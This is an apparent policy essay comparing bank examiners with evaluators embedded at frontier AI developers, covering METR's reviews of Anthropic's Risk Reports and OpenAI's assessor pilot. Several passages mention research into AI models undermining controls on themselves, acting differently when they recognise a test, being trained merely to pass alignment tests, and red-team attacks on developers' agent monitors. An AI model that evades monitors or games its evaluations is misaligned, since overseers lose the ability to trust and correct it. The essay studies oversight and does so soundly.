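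Privacy policies are a discouraging precedent, because many companies learned to write long, vague ones that permitted nearly anything they might want to do. Companies may also give fewer warnings about risks if they expect plaintiffs to quote them. In November several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the developers' own warnings against them, including a statement in Anthropic's offering document that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law, however, discourages such omissions by punishing companies for leaving out a known risk.

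There is little evidence yet that liability has weakened the frameworks. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, reported a warning by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that many of the companies were quietly walking back their commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons for the rewrite, and the promise was in its voluntary policy. A possible $1 million penalty also gives a company of that size little reason to rewrite anything, and equally little reason to comply. If California raised the penalty, it would strengthen both incentives.

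The better remedy is a minimum that companies cannot lower, like the one in the SEC's rule for investment funds. The European duty to mitigate systemic risk works similarly. California may be moving in this direction. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

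With a minimum in place, the law could be lenient when developers miss more ambitious targets. A developer that missed a target above the minimum, found the lapse itself and reported it within, say, 15 days could owe an explanation and a correction, but no penalty. One that hid the lapse would pay the full penalty. In the example, the minimum might be testing in every language the company sells the model in. If that were eight languages, the developer that tested in nine would have to report the one it missed, and the rival that tested in three would be breaking the law.

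## Resident examiners and outside reviewers inside AI developers

A legal duty to follow a safety framework has little effect if nobody outside the company learns of a breach. Supervisors of the largest American banks address this problem by stationing government examiners inside each bank all year. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compared those examiners with six METR staff who had begun working inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.

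### How resident bank examiners work

Federal law lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them. If it switches from a national to a state charter, other examiners take over.

Banks pay for this supervision but do not control the examiners' pay. The agency charges each bank a fee based mainly on its assets and pays the examiners itself. A bank with a poor rating pays a surcharge, so it cannot save money by quarreling with its examiners. Examiners commit a crime if they accept a gift from a bank they examine.

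Bank examiners' findings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. This encourages bankers to be frank and keeps a bad rating from starting a run on deposits. Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the examiners are doing their job.

Examiners can do without publicity because their agencies can require changes. They usually start with a written "matter requiring attention", which the bank must correct. If it does not, the agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. In February 2018, after the scandal over unwanted accounts, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 and kept that limit until June 2025. A similar order might bar a frontier developer from training a larger model until it had repaired its controls.

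### Whether examiners make banks safer

Supervisors spend extra time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing similar banks that rank differently by size within their Federal Reserve districts. Federal Reserve staff in each of the 12 districts spend extra hours on the largest banks there, and a bank with $20 billion of assets might be among the five largest in one district but far down the list in another. Banks that ranked high in their district held safer loans and suffered less in downturns than similar banks that ranked lower in theirs, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

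This is good evidence that attention from supervisors reduces risk, but only indirect evidence for embedded evaluators, because the supervisors had legal powers and the study measured hours of attention, not residence inside the bank. The largest banks, where resident teams work, also have no close match in another district.

The examiner's employer also matters. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two, and found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did.

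In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described excessive deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. Supervisors thought they needed a bank's goodwill to get information, although the law already entitled them to it. One employee told Beim they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job.

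Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the consensus. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and lost the job after seven months. She said her managers had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that she lost her job over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

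Examiners can also look in the wrong place or fail to follow up. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 of them worked inside JPMorgan, but none in the Chief Investment Office, where traders were losing billions. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei called in September for every frontier developer to embed outside evaluators, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case. Outsiders used to test models mostly just before release, too late to catch something like the Hugging Face break-in. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company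 monitors the model, which nobody can learn from the model alone.

METR's team at Anthropic has company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the team's access to internal systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

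METR does not depend on Anthropic for money. It relies on donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August. METR does accept a large amount of free model use from developers. Anthropic therefore cannot punish METR by cutting a fee, but it could withdraw the access that METR's most valuable work depends on.

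Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Both have less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture fits that standard awkwardly, because it and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a similar partnership would raise serious doubts about an auditor's independence.

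In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of these people, that METR has too few staff, and that it has no authority Anthropic could not revoke. METR could address the social ties by keeping certain people off particular assessments, though experts are scarce, but it cannot fix its lack of authority by itself.

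### OpenAI's four agreements

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

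Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including whether training rewards such behaviour and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has Anthropic as an investor, so any bias might run against OpenAI.

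Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and has already used that right. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and that it may therefore be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). A bank examiner could demand the missing records, whereas Apollo can only tell the public. That disclosure at least lets readers know that an inconclusive result may come from limited access.

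*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners but finds that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A fair reason to start small is that every outsider with access is another possible route to a developer's secrets. METR reported two security incidents of its own this year, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

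| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All the bank's affairs, by law | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | An agreed scope |
| Funding | A government agency, from fees the bank must pay | Donations, plus free model use | METR relies on donations; Apollo Research and Goodfire also sell products |
| Publication | Findings stay confidential | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish, but OpenAI may ask for a delay |
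| Redaction | Rarely an issue, since findings are secret | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can require it for confidential information |
| Ending the arrangement | The bank cannot end it | Anthropic can withdraw access | Short terms, such as four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce |
| Power to require change | Orders, fines and removal of executives | None | None |

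Embedded evaluators cannot give orders, so they depend on publicity. Redaction therefore limits their influence much more than secrecy limits that of bank examiners, who work in secret but can give orders. If a developer removes the most persuasive evidence from a report, it weakens the only pressure the evaluator can apply.

### What METR has found

METR's work with Anthropic began with less access. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR had access to internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and then a revised version.

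The most detailed criticism came in May, in METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that its models could not automate research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

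METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do this work, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR published its reviews of both the original report and Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended reading the review of the original. Without that review, a company could fix its mistakes before publication and readers would not know it had made them.

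METR's *Updates* lists an October 20 review of the August report's section on misaligned models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. In November METR reached a similar conclusion about automated research, though it disagreed with Anthropic about how clearly the models were below the threshold.

The same day, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were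 near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it described in October, perhaps because the work had started in August. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms still improved on those of a four-company pilot earlier in the year. In that pilot, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

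METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that an employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI. These tests are closer to an ordinary internal audit than METR's other projects are. A monitor either catches an attack or misses it, so the result depends much less on how anyone interprets a framework.

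In all three reviews of this year's Risk Reports, METR accepted that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond if its resident evaluators concluded, two weeks before a release, that the risk was high.

### External review under Anthropic's policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) also provides for external review, separate from the embedded team. External review is compulsory when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its AI research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) requests a review. A report is "significantly redacted" if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the board or the LTBT can each decide that a report meets this definition.

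Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with the board and with the LTBT's approval. Reviewers must know how tests of AI models can mislead, and their organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation must not have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. These rules are stricter than a general promise of independence, and they would exclude some of the ties that Gyges warns about.

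Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, no more than a week after the board and the LTBT do. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must not reveal confidential information, but they can criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review. A review that the LTBT requests may stay private.

The main weakness is the timing of the review. The chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board, so reviewers can find a serious flaw weeks after management has acted on the report. Anthropic wants to work toward finishing the review before the directors and trustees consider the report, but management would still have made its decision by then.

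METR's reviews of the February and August reports cover mostly the same topics. The AI research threshold did not require either review, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model in those reports crossed it.

### Following the procedure and accepting the risk

The roughly yearly compliance review covers only whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, whether the chief executive and the RSO approved them, and whether at least 200 employees saw the full text. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the results, and no results appear to be public. The embedded evaluators' published reports are no substitute, because they mostly concern the evidence about risk.

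Anthropic could have followed its policy exactly in drafting the February Risk Report, collecting internal feedback, obtaining both approvals and publishing it, and the staff survey would still have been weak evidence. Conversely, Anthropic's three-day delay in testing during the policy's first year breached procedure but probably made nobody less safe.

Suppose Anthropic and METR agreed that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe over the next year. METR could judge whether the tests support that figure, but its expertise would not settle whether the public should accept the risk in return for the model's benefits. Reviewers of AI models have no figure for acceptable risk to apply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set one for reactors in 1986. Its goal was that, for people living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than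 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.

Evaluators may not agree on how to estimate the probability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish more of the evidence, so that the field can develop standards without relying on private judgement. Embedded evaluators can help only if the developer lets them publish what they see.

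### What embedded evaluators add to internal checks

An embedded evaluator may read the same test results as an internal auditor, but the evaluator's salary and promotion do not depend on the developer. The evaluator can also report publicly what an internal auditor would normally tell only the board. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can notice when one company omits a check that the other considers routine, a comparison that internal auditors can rarely make.

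If managers reinterpreted a test to bring a score of 62 under a limit of 50, an embedded evaluator could see both scores, ask whether anyone had also looked for errors that made the score too low, and publish the answer. The developer could still release the model, but it could give such findings more force by letting its safety officer put a release on hold whenever an embedded evaluator reports an unresolved problem.

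The evaluator's position is less secure than an internal auditor's under the Basel Committee's guidance, which puts the board in charge of appointing the head of audit. METR's presence at Anthropic depends on an agreement and a public pledge. Version 3.4 of the RSP, which predates the agreement, does not require embedded evaluators. Evaluators may soften criticism to keep their access, even if the company never threatens to end it. Supervisors at the New York Fed deferred to banks that could not remove them, so evaluators whose access depends on the company's consent have more reason to be cautious.

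A contract can reduce this pressure. Anthropic could guarantee evaluators access for a year at a time, long enough to cover several major releases. Only its Long-Term Benefit Trust could end the contract early. If it did, the evaluators would keep their access for another 90 days and could publish their account of the dispute. OpenAI could give its Safety and Security Committee the same power to end a contract early. A developer could still refuse to renew the contract after the year, whereas a bank cannot end its examiners' access.
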